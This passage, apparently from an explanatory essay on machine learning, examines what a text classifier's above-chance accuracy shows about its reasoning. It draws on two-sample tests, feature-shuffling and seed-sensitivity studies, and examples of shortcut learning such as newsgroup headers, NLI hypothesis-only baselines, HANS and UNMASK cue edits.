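F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines what share of a label's texts a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. The values here are averages over the labels.

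Participants saw a text that both classifiers had given the same label, with up to three highlighted fragments as each classifier's explanation. They chose the more reasonable classifier and said whether they were confident. A correct choice scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if not, a wrong choice scored -1 or -0.5 on the same basis, and "no preference" scored 0. The researchers tested nine explanation methods, including two that highlighted fragments at random, on 100 texts from each data set. Both classifiers had labelled half of these texts correctly and the other half incorrectly. Three online workers answered each question about the reviews, and one student or graduate in a relevant field answered each question about the abstracts.

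On the reviews, average scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.07. The best method did not significantly outperform random highlighting, and participants often disagreed with each other. If everyone had answered confidently, a score of 0.07 would mean choosing the better classifier 53.5% of the time. On the abstracts, the best method scored 0.12 overall and 0.24 when both classifiers had labelled the text correctly. On the same assumption, 0.24 would mean choosing correctly 62% of the time. When both classifiers were wrong, no method scored above 0.03.

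Participants also tended to prefer whichever explanation had more highlighted fragments. LIME scored only −0.02 on the reviews and 0.03 on the abstracts when people had to recognise the better classifier, but it did best in a separate task where they guessed the predicted label from the highlighted fragments alone.

A performance check would easily have shown which of the two review classifiers was better. If we treat their F1 scores as accuracies and their errors as independent, the better one would score higher on a sample of 200 labelled reviews about 99 times in 100. For someone without labelled data, labelling 200 reviews is probably a better use of an afternoon than studying explanations.

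Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation should itself count as a form of evaluation. Accuracy measures only surface competence, they say, since two models can produce identical outputs through very different mechanisms. Interpretation could help people fix known failures, detect faulty mechanisms behind correct outputs, and predict failures that no test has yet revealed.

For this to work, they say, claims about a model's mechanism must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first reading would mean that the model infers gender from the profession. The training data can't distinguish between these readings, but new sentences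 about female doctors or male nurses could.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all three. Attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, meet none. The argument is a good reason to develop better methods and look beyond accuracy, but current explanations can't replace the performance check.

Explanation can still be useful when a classifier fails the check. Suppose a company has used a classifier no better than chance to sort job applications. A rejected applicant can still ask which words led to the rejection, and Murdoch and colleagues note that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy in such an audit. An explanation with high descriptive accuracy would identify those words, but it wouldn't show what makes a good application.

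## What above-chance accuracy establishes

If a classifier beats the baseline on unseen texts, its predictions carry information about the label, and it has picked up something in the texts that is associated with the label. A short proof establishes both conclusions, but it shows almost nothing about what the classifier has picked up.

### From accuracy to dependence

Take a new text at random, and write T for the text, Y for its true label and Ŷ for the classifier's prediction. Two quantities are statistically independent if learning one never changes the probabilities of the other, and dependent if it sometimes does. The result is as follows:

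*If the probability that Ŷ = Y is greater than the share of the most frequent label, then Ŷ and Y are dependent, and so are T and Y.*

To prove the first half, suppose that Ŷ and Y were independent. The classifier's accuracy would then be the same weighted average as for someone who guesses without reading, q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_K·p_K from the comparison of baselines. This average can't exceed the largest share pₖ, so an accuracy above that share rules out independence.

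The classifier computes Ŷ from T alone, so if T were independent of Y, Ŷ would be too. Since Ŷ depends on Y, T must also depend on Y.

The proof has two conditions that are easy to violate in practice. First, the classifier must have learned nothing from the test texts or their labels, so the inference fails if it has memorised duplicates of them. Second, the text must be the classifier's only input. If the software also passes it a customer number or a row number, the information about the label could come from that number.

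When both conditions hold, the classifier must rely on something in the text. If no change to a text could alter its output, it would give every text the same label, and its accuracy could not exceed the share of texts that have the most common label.

The accuracy also sets a lower limit on how strongly texts and labels depend on each other. Glander's first classifier answered "liked" for 84% of the reviews whose writers liked the item and for 34% of the others, a gap of 50 points. With two labels, this gap equals 2b − 1, where b is the balanced accuracy. The largest gap that any classifier could produce is the total variation distance between the two groups, which ranges from 0 (the groups have the same distribution) to 1 (no text could occur in both). Her result therefore puts that distance at about 0.50 or more, allowing for sampling error. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous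 Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses the same link between accuracy and total variation to compare road-test data.

### Where the converse fails

A classifier's predictions can be informative about the labels even when its accuracy is at or below the baseline. This was true of the earlier classifier with 88% accuracy against a 90% baseline, and of the one that scored 12% because its label names were swapped.

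Texts can also carry plenty of information about the label even when no classifier can beat the baseline. Suppose a shop wants to find the 100 complaints among 1,000 messages. The word "refund" appears in 250 messages, including all 100 complaints. A message with "refund" therefore has a 40% chance of being a complaint, and a message without it has no chance.

If "refund" is the only clue available, the most accurate policy is to answer "not a complaint" every time, because even a message with "refund" is more likely to be something else. This policy has an accuracy of 90%, the majority-class baseline. A classifier that flags every message with "refund" has an accuracy of only 85%, but its balanced accuracy is 92% because it correctly classifies every complaint and 750 of the other 900 messages.

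The problem disappears when the two labels are equally common. If positive and negative texts differ in distribution at all, some set of texts is more common among the positive texts than among the negative ones, and a classifier that answers "positive" for exactly that set will be right more than half the time. However, a given training procedure may not find such a classifier.

### Accuracy as a two-sample test

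The two-sample problem is the question of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. According to Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, analysts who check whether a classifier's accuracy is significantly different from chance are implicitly performing a two-sample test. For film reviews, the two samples are the positive and negative reviews, and the null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution.

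Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a classifier's accuracy to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They take two samples of equal size, label one 0 and the other 1, shuffle them together, and split the result into training and test sets. They then train a classifier to tell the samples apart and measure its accuracy on the test set. A binomial test on that accuracy gives the p-value.

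They tried the method on papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference, using a small neural network as the classifier. Each test looked for a difference between two categories of paper, such as neuroscience and Bayesian inference, with 138 to 394 papers in the test set. They repeated each comparison 500 times at a significance level of 1%. The classifier test detected the difference every time for all five pairs of categories, and none of the six rival tests did. When both samples contained papers on Bayesian inference, the classifier test gave a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

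A perfect detection rate shows that the papers differ, but not how. To find out, Lopez-Paz and Oquab had to inspect what the network had learned. The features it associated most with Bayesian inference were word stems such as "infer" and "markov", while those for statistical learning theory included "inequ" and "tight". These differences look sensible, but any others could have produced the same detection rate.

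Their experiments with images show that the difference a classifier detects may have little to do with what people care about. They tried to judge the quality of image generators by training classifiers to tell generated pictures from real photographs. Accuracy was nearly perfect however good or bad the pictures looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in all of them. The classifiers had correctly detected that the two samples differed, but their accuracy was useless as a measure of how realistic the pictures looked.

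### This classifier or any classifier

A two-sample test is about the data, but someone explaining a decision is interested in one particular classifier. In *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) define two accuracies that are easy to confuse. The accuracy of a predictor is the probability that one trained model labels a new item correctly. The accuracy of a learning algorithm is this probability averaged over all the training sets the algorithm might have received.

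Testing a finished classifier on held-out data estimates that classifier's accuracy. Cross-validation trains a different model for each fold, so its average reflects the training algorithm more than any single model. The model that the builder finally uses and explains may not be one of them. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* reports the mean and standard deviation over repeated training runs and analyses the uncertainty from the test set separately.

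If any classifier truly beats the baseline, the texts and labels are statistically dependent. But one classifier's failure is weak evidence about how others would perform. Huq and colleagues' word-frequency classifier barely beat chance, while their probes did far better on the same questions and documents. Someone who had tried only word frequencies might have concluded that the documents contained almost no information about the label.

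A good classifier can also fail a significance test because the test set is too small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of the test, which is the probability that a classifier with a true accuracy of ½ + ε will pass:

power = Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here n is the number of test texts, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a significance level of 5%. If the true accuracy is 55%, then ε is 0.05. With 200 test texts, the power is 41%, so the classifier would fail the significance test about six times in ten. With 1,000 texts, the power rises to 94%. Moving texts from the training set to the test set would increase n, but the classifier would have less to learn from, so ε would probably shrink.

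### Why accuracy can be a weak test statistic

Accuracy ignores much of a classifier's output. A correct answer counts the same whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99. In the "refund" example, the dependence is clear from the best classifier's probabilities of 0.4 and 0, but not from its accuracy.

Rosenblatt and colleagues used simulations to compare tests based on classification accuracy with tests that compare two groups directly. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 40 observations split between two groups whose averages differed, and 23 measurements per observation. The direct tests detected the difference more often, especially when it was of intermediate size. This is partly because accuracy on 40 observations can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and partly because setting observations aside for testing leaves fewer for training.

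An early version of the paper, *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2017), includes an example with real brain scans. About 200 people had each heard 40 sounds, half of them human speech, and the researchers looked for brain regions whose activity differed between speech and other sounds. They found 441 such regions with the accuracy test and 1,232 by comparing the averages directly, including 399 of the 441.

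Kim and colleagues derived the loss for a case where both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. With equal group sizes, the accuracy test has an efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56, relative to the best test, so it needs roughly 1.8 times as many observations to detect the same difference.

Several researchers have proposed tests that lose less information. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) test the classifier's probabilities instead of its accuracy. They argue that this loses no information with enough data, because the probabilities can be converted directly into the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is in one group than in the other. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) avoid training. They construct an artificial path from one sample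 to the other and check whether it looks the same in reverse, as it should if the distributions match.

These findings seem to conflict with Lopez-Paz and Oquab's excellent results on conference papers. Rosenblatt and colleagues reply that those experiments had many observations relative to the number of measurements, which gave the network enough data to learn useful features. Kim and colleagues' practical advice fits both sets of results. They recommend using a tailored test when data are scarce and the researcher can specify the expected difference, and using classification accuracy when data are plentiful or highly structured and the difference is hard to specify in advance. Large collections of reviews are closer to the second case.

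Low power matters only when a classifier fails the test. If it passes, the result is as good as a significant result from any other valid test. A more powerful two-sample test couldn't replace the performance check, because it would show only that positive and negative reviews differ, not that this classifier can tell them apart. The 2017 version makes the same exception for brain-computer interfaces and clinical diagnosis, where people need to know whether a particular predictor can extract the information.

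### Two cues and three classifiers

The proof shows that the text as a whole depends on the label. It doesn't identify which part of the text is responsible, and several parts could be.

Suppose a set of film reviews is half positive and half negative. Each review contains one sentiment word, such as "superb" or "dreadful", and one rating, such as "8/10" or "3/10". The word matches the true label in 90% of reviews, and so does the rating. The word and the rating are independent given the label, so within each class, reviews with a misleading word are no more likely than others to have a misleading rating.

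One classifier uses only the word, and another uses only the rating. Both are 90% accurate. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of reviews and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. On the other 18%, only one is right.

A third classifier uses both cues, but it is no more accurate than a classifier that uses one. When the cues agree, it follows them and is right 81 times out of 82. When they conflict, each is equally likely to be correct, so the classifier can only guess. Its accuracy is 81% + ½ × 18% = 90%. Any other way of settling the conflicts, such as following the rating only in long reviews, would also give 90%, as long as length is unrelated to which cue is right.

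The classifiers can be told apart by deleting one of the cues:

| Classifier uses | Original reviews | Ratings deleted | Sentiment words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Rating only | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The table assumes that a classifier with no cue left gives every review the same label and that the third classifier follows whichever cue remains. If a website that publishes these reviews moved the ratings into a separate box, the rating-only classifier would be no better than guessing, and no one could have predicted this from its held-out accuracy.

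The first two classifiers disagree on 18% of the original reviews, so comparing their predictions would at least show that they differ. But if the cues always matched each other, the two classifiers would agree on every review from that source, and no amount of test data from it could show which cue either of them used.

### Shuffling features within a label

Sometimes features predict the label only in combination. For example, a dataset might contain only four short verdicts, in equal numbers: "good" and "not bad", which are positive, and "bad" and "not good", which are negative. The words "good", "bad" and "not" each appear in half of the positive verdicts and half of the negative ones, so no word predicts the label by itself, but a classifier that considers them together can be right every time.

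Ojala and Garriga's second test detects whether a classifier benefits from combinations like this. The label-permutation test breaks every link between features and labels, while this one leaves each feature's own link intact:

1. Train the classifier on the original data and record its accuracy.
2. Take all the texts with one label and shuffle the values of one feature among them. Do the same for every other feature, with a fresh shuffle each time.
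3. Repeat this for the texts with each of the other labels.
4. Train and score a new classifier on the shuffled data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and count how many shuffled runs do at least as well as the original. Calculate the p-value as in the label-permutation test.

Suppose the four verdicts have two features, the presence of "not" and the choice between "good" and "bad". This shuffling moves "not" around among the positive verdicts, so about a quarter of them become "not good" and another quarter become "bad". The same happens to the negatives, so all four verdicts end up equally common under both labels, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. With a few hundred texts and 1,000 shuffles, practically no shuffled run would match the original accuracy, and the p-value would be 1/1,001.

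In the two-cue example, the same test would usually give a non-significant p-value. The word and the rating are already independent within each label, so shuffling them produces data with the same distribution as the original, and the classifiers would still score about 90%.

Ojala and Garriga illustrate the test with two toy data sets that their classifier labels without error. Both contain a real class structure, so shuffling the labels can't distinguish them, but shuffling features within classes can, because combinations of features matter in only one of them. Two classifiers can therefore get perfect scores by using different kinds of pattern.

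A large p-value is harder to interpret than a small one. The features may be independent within each label, they may be dependent in ways that don't help predict the label, or they may combine in useful ways that this type of classifier can't exploit. For example, a model that adds up one weight per word can't learn the rule behind the four verdicts, however many examples it is trained on.

The result of this test depends on how the builder defined the features, so a small p-value doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier uses word order. In a table of word counts, for example, "It was good, not bad" and "It was bad, not good" have identical rows. A classifier trained on such a table can't use word order, so a small p-value would mean that it benefits from information about which words occur together.

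Suppose instead that each feature is the word at a given position in the text. Shuffling the words at each position among texts with the same label builds new texts whose words each come from a different review. This destroys the word order, but it also changes which words occur together, so a fall in accuracy could be due to either. Shuffling the words inside each text is a cleaner test of word order because every text keeps the same words. If a classifier trained and tested on these scrambled texts does as well as the original, the task doesn't require word order, though the original classifier may still use it.

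### Two hundred models that differ only in their seed

The same training procedure can also produce equally accurate classifiers that make decisions differently. Training most neural networks involves some randomness, controlled by a number called the random seed. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) studied how much the seed affects explanations in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model 200 times on the same texts with the same settings, changing only the seed. The seed determined the order of the training texts, the initial weights of the classification layer, and which neurons the software temporarily switched off during training.

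The researchers then kept a set of models whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They compared explanations only on texts where all these models predicted the same label, so neither accuracy nor the predictions on those texts gave any reason to prefer one model to another.

They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score back through the layers until each word has a share. Unlike LIME, it uses no random sampling, so any differences between the explanations had to come from the models. For each text, the researchers correlated one model's word scores with the average scores of the other models, repeated this for every model, and averaged the results. The average would be 1 for identical explanations and about 0 for random ones.

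The simplest task used 10,000 ten-word sentences, which contained the name "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The researchers kept 100 models, all with 100% accuracy, and compared their explanations on 80 sentences. The explanations were almost perfectly correlated, and only the name had a high score. Models trained on scrambled versions of the sentences also reached 100% accuracy, as one would expect when a single word determines the label, but their explanations were slightly less stable.

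For another task, the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" determined the label. The models could still learn this perfectly, but for sentences without "John", the correlation was only about 0.7. The method can score only the words in a sentence, and these sentences got their label because "John" was absent.

A correlation of 0.7 with the average overstates how similar two individual explanations are, because averaging removes most of the differences between models. If the models differ from the average in unrelated ways, the explanations from two models picked at random would have a correlation of about 0.7², or 0.5. Someone who trained the classifier twice could get noticeably different lists of important words for the same sentence, even though both versions made the same prediction and had perfect accuracy.

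Loncour and colleagues also tried two realistic tasks. Models that sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics were 99.8% accurate, and those that sorted French press articles into information and opinion were about 96% accurate. The stability of the explanations differed significantly between the tasks. The researchers suspect this is because astrophysics and mathematics have more distinctive vocabularies, but they note that text length and language could also play a part. In the same group's earlier study, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned the French model CamemBERT 200 times on 8,000 journalistic texts. They also included a simpler model whose training always converges to the same solution, so its explanations can't vary with the seed.

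Part of the variation may come from the explanation method, so these experiments don't prove that the models used different words. For the scrambled sentences, Loncour and colleagues suspect that the method picked up small relations between words that should not have mattered. In either case, a classifier's accuracy and its prediction for a text aren't enough to determine which explanation the software will produce.

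### From the average to one decision

An explanation usually concerns a single decision, while accuracy is an average over many. Lopez-Paz and Oquab allow each item its own probability of being classified correctly when they derive the distribution of their test statistic. The expected accuracy is the mean of these probabilities, and very different sets of probabilities can have the same mean.

One simple way to interpret an accuracy figure is to suppose that the classifier knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. If there are two equally common labels and it knows a share s of the answers, half of its guesses will be right, so its accuracy is

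a = s + ½(1 − s)

which gives s = 2a − 1. A classifier with an accuracy of 76% would therefore know 52% of the answers and guess the other 48%. Of every 76 correct answers, 24 would be lucky guesses. If someone chose a correct prediction to explain, there would be almost a one-in-three chance that the explanation described a coin toss.

The calculation is right, but it rests entirely on the assumption that every text is either known or guessed. Other patterns also produce 76%:

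| Pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Certain to be right on 52% of texts, a coin toss on 48% | 52% + 24% = 76% |
| The same 76% chance of being right on every text | 76% |
| A 95% chance on four texts in five, always wrong on the fifth | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 0% = 76% |

The last pattern could arise if a fifth of the reviews were sarcastic and the classifier took them all literally. It would not be guessing on those reviews, and an explanation might show which words misled it. We can't tell from accuracy alone which pattern we have. The share of texts the classifier is certain to get right could be anything from zero, as in the second row, to 76%, in which case it would always be wrong on the rest.

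The result also depends on how we assume the classifier guesses. If Glander's first classifier guessed "liked" for every review it had not learned to classify, and those reviews had the same mix of labels as the rest, then its 76.1% accuracy and 55.9% baseline imply that it had learned to classify only (76.1 − 55.9) / (100 − 55.9) = 46% of the reviews.

Splitting the test set into groups and calculating the accuracy of each can rule out some of these patterns. In the sarcasm example, someone who labelled a few hundred reviews as sarcastic or literal would soon find the problem. But each review belongs to many groups, so the choice of grouping matters. Glander's classifier was right on 84% of the reviews by customers who liked the item and on 66% of the others. If we group the reviews by its prediction instead, it was right 76% of the time for both "liked" and "not liked". The second grouping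 is more useful to someone with a new review, who knows the prediction but not what the customer thought.

Reviews in a narrower group resemble the review in question more closely, but there are fewer of them. With 50 reviews in a group and an accuracy of 76%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 percentage points in each direction. Searching enough small groups will also turn up some with very low accuracy by chance.

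A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, about 71% of the reviews it gives a 0.71 probability of being positive should be positive. To check this, the builder groups the test texts by probability range and compares the average probability in each group with the share of positives. If the two match well, the probability for a single review is more informative than the overall accuracy. An error should be rare when the classifier gives a probability of 0.99 and almost as likely as not when it gives 0.52.

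A calibrated classifier's probabilities would distinguish the first two patterns in the table. They would be 0, 0.5 and 1 if the classifier was always right on some texts and guessed on the rest, but only 0.24 and 0.76 if it had the same chance of being right on every text. But calibration is an average over all the texts with the same reported probability. A classifier that always reports 0.5 on balanced data is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the classes apart. One that reports 0.76 or 0.24 for every review could also be calibrated and still get every sarcastic review wrong, if it did well enough on the others.

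The word-only classifier from the two-cue example has the same weakness. It is perfectly calibrated, and it outputs 0.9 for reviews with a positive word and 0.1 for reviews with a negative one. Yet it is right about 99% of the time when the rating agrees with the word and only half the time when the two conflict. Someone who reads both "superb" and "3/10" in a review has good reason to doubt the 0.9, even though every check on the classifier's average performance supports it.

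## Accurate classifiers that rely on shortcuts

Clever Hans was a horse that answered arithmetic questions for German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and only 2 of 35 when he could not.

Step 4 of the argument from accuracy is that a classifier decides for reasons that belong to the task. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is meant to measure. A classifier that uses a shortcut, such as the invented one that read only the ratings in film reviews, can be just as accurate as one that doesn't. Researchers have found many real cases, mostly by changing the test texts.

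### Message headers in newsgroup posts

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their newsgroup classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME's explanations highlighted the header words mentioned earlier, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the two classes were equally common, labeling every text that contains "Posting" as atheism and every other text as Christianity would be right about 72% of the time.

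The researchers collected 819 web pages for each class to see how much the classifier had learned about religion. They also trained a second version after removing many of the features they expected to be useless outside the newsgroups.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on web pages. The original classifier's 57.3% accuracy on them is still about six standard errors above chance, so it had learned something that applied outside the newsgroups.

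The headers can't explain all of its loss of accuracy, because the cleaned version also lost almost 20 points on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the classifier picked up the names of people who posted often, even without headers. Web pages may also differ from newsgroup posts in length and style. Testing on a new source can therefore reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

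In this case, the explanations helped fix the problem. Ten people with no machine-learning expertise marked words in LIME's explanations that seemed irrelevant to the task, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After two more rounds with other participants, average accuracy on the web pages improved, although none of the participants had seen those pages. Each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work.

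### Guessing the label from half the input

Some of the best-known shortcuts come from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. Nobody should be able to tell whether "The man is asleep" contradicts a premise without reading the premise.

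In 2018, Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone and found that these classifiers could often predict the label. A classifier that receives too little of the input to do the task properly is called a partial-input baseline. If it beats chance, the part it receives must contain clues to the label.

These clues often come from the way people wrote the examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that the words "cat" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words predict contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

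*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports figures that allow a rough estimate of how much one clue helps in guessing the label. In its sample from MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, the three labels were equally common. The hypothesis contained at least one of 21 negation words in 31.6% of contradictions, and 53% of all pairs whose hypothesis contained such a word were contradictions. Suppose someone answers "contradiction" whenever they see one of these words, and otherwise gives whichever of the other two labels is more common among the remaining pairs. They will be right at least 39% of the time without reading a premise, compared with 33% for guessing. A trained classifier can combine many such clues.

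Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, searched for these clues systematically. For every word in SNLI and each label, they calculated

z = (p̂ − ⅓) / √(⅓ · ⅔ / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p̂ is the share of those occurrences in pairs with that label. Because they tested 28,000 words, they required a z of about 5 before counting a word as a clue. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. Very many words reached it, including ordinary ones like "for" and "there".

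A successful partial-input baseline shows that a classifier could use a shortcut, but a classifier given the whole input might not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger made this point in the title of their 2022 paper, *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*.

Gardner and colleagues therefore also tested a trained model, giving single-word inputs to ALBERT, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most associated with it and the 50 least associated. The first group produced a higher average probability for the label than the second, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the same words might have different effects in ordinary sentences.

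### Sentences that share words

A partial-input baseline can't detect a clue that requires both sentences. One such clue is word overlap, because entailed hypotheses in MNLI tend to repeat words from their premises. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues created a test set called HANS in which the hypothesis always reuses words from the premise but follows from it only half the time.

Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa three times each on MNLI, then tested them on HANS. The table gives their average accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow (the example sentences are invented).

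| What the hypothesis reuses | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The judge was thanked by the lawyer. | The judge thanked the lawyer. | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| An unbroken series of words | The nurse behind the pilot laughed. | The pilot laughed. | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| A complete clause or phrase | If the train was late, the guests left. | The train was late. | 5.3% | 40.7% |

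BERT was 84.6% accurate on ordinary held-out pairs from MNLI but only 52.4% accurate on HANS. It answered "entailment" for almost every HANS pair rather than guessing at random, so it was right on more than 97% of the pairs where the hypothesis followed and about 5% of those where it didn't. RoBERTa was 74.5% accurate on HANS overall.

The three BERT models differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracies was 0.2 points on MNLI but 9.8 points on the pairs in the table's first row. Models with nearly the same held-out accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how much they rely on a shortcut.

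HANS tests only for a shortcut that its designers already suspected. BERT's low score also doesn't prove that word overlap caused its errors, since BERT might have handled passives and conditionals poorly. Overlap is the more likely cause, though, because BERT gave the same answer almost every time. If grammar were the problem, it would probably have made more errors in the other direction too. A more direct test would change the overlap while keeping the correct label the same.

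### Editing cues out of a text

Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure, UNMASK, does this for cues that no researcher has to specify in advance:

1. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads small batches of texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false for any given text. For 5,000 pairs from MNLI, it proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the software removed duplicates and faulty code.
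2. The software tests whether each pattern is associated with a label in one part of the sample, then repeats the test on the rest. It ranks the surviving patterns by the strength of the association, how often they occur, and how well they predict the label. The top ten go forward.
3. The software checks texts that contain a pattern but don't have the label associated with it. If the classifier gives them that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent, the pattern stays in.
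4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code from the first step confirms that the pattern is gone. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, then labels the new text without seeing the intended answer.
5. The software compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after each accepted edit.

The change for one text is

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

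The study counts a classifier as relying on a cue if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the cue in texts with the associated label to the odds of finding it in other texts, and a value of 1 means no association. The results for MNLI follow.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean Δp (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
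|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than 50% word overlap | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| More than 40% overlap by a stricter measure | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
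| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| An absolute word in each sentence, but a negative one in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
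| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six, and each model relied on the same cues in all three training runs. Both models learned from the same data, so the associations in the data can't explain the difference.

Ravuru and Srivastava are also right that a model won't necessarily use a cue with a strong association, but the last cue, with an odds ratio of 10, is a poor example. Its mean change of −7.4 points is larger than the changes for two of the cues that BERT did rely on, and it failed the significance test with only 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation in the hypothesis.

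If the true effect is as large as the observed one, a test on 27 pairs would detect it only 34% of the time at the 5% significance level, and about 15% of the time at the 1% level the study used. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that the effect is small enough to suggest that the models really don't use the cue. But measured in standard deviations across pairs, the effect is 0.32, which is larger than the 0.28 for negation, which passed. So we don't know whether the models use this cue.

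The edits often remove several cues at once, so the fall in probability is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. An edit can also change which label is correct, and the probability may then fall for a good reason. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

An edit can also pass the code's check without removing the feature it was meant to remove. In the study's example, the original hypothesis says that "no one knows" a style of building. The edited version calls the style "unknown" and introduces "cannot", which isn't on the list of 21 negation words, so the code reports that the negation is gone. A classifier that responds to negation in general might hardly react to this edit, and the test would then underestimate how much it relies on negation.

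### Do sentiment classifiers ignore sentiment words?

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to BERT classifiers for two collections of film reviews, IMDb and SST-2. The cues it found were groups of sentiment words like "superb" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Eight cues for IMDb and five for SST-2 occurred often enough to test, and none qualified. The average change in probability was only 0.67 points for IMDb and 0.26 for SST-2.

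The paper interprets this result in two ways. It describes the cues as correlations that the models have learned to ignore, but it also says that sentiment words are what the task measures. If the second description is right, a good classifier should use these words.

The requirement to preserve the label offers a better explanation. Suppose an edit changes "the acting is superb" to "the acting is a joy to watch". A classifier that understands praise in any wording should still call the review positive. Different edits would affect two simple classifiers as follows:

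| Edit | Classifier that recognises only "superb" | Classifier that recognises praise in any wording |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "superb" | Probability falls | Probability falls |
| Replace "superb" with "dreadful" | Probability falls | Probability falls |
| Replace "superb" with "a joy to watch" | Probability falls | Probability stays about the same |

UNMASK's edits are closest to the last row. The small changes suggest that BERT doesn't depend on these exact words, but they don't show that it ignores them. Long reviews make the test even less informative. IMDb reviews in the study average 231 words, so even a classifier that only counts sentiment words might barely change its probability when one disappears.

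Another of the study's experiments suggests that BERT does use these words. Erasing the directions in BERT's internal activations that corresponded to the eight IMDb cues lowered accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22%. Erasure can also remove other information about sentiment, so the drop isn't proof. A more direct test would be to delete the words or replace them with their opposites, leaving the rest of the review unchanged.

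### Edits that change the label

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, as UNMASK does. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label.

Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, often work as sensitivity tests. People make small edits to texts from a test set and record the correct label for each edited text. A classifier that relies on a shortcut may label the original correctly but get the edited version wrong.

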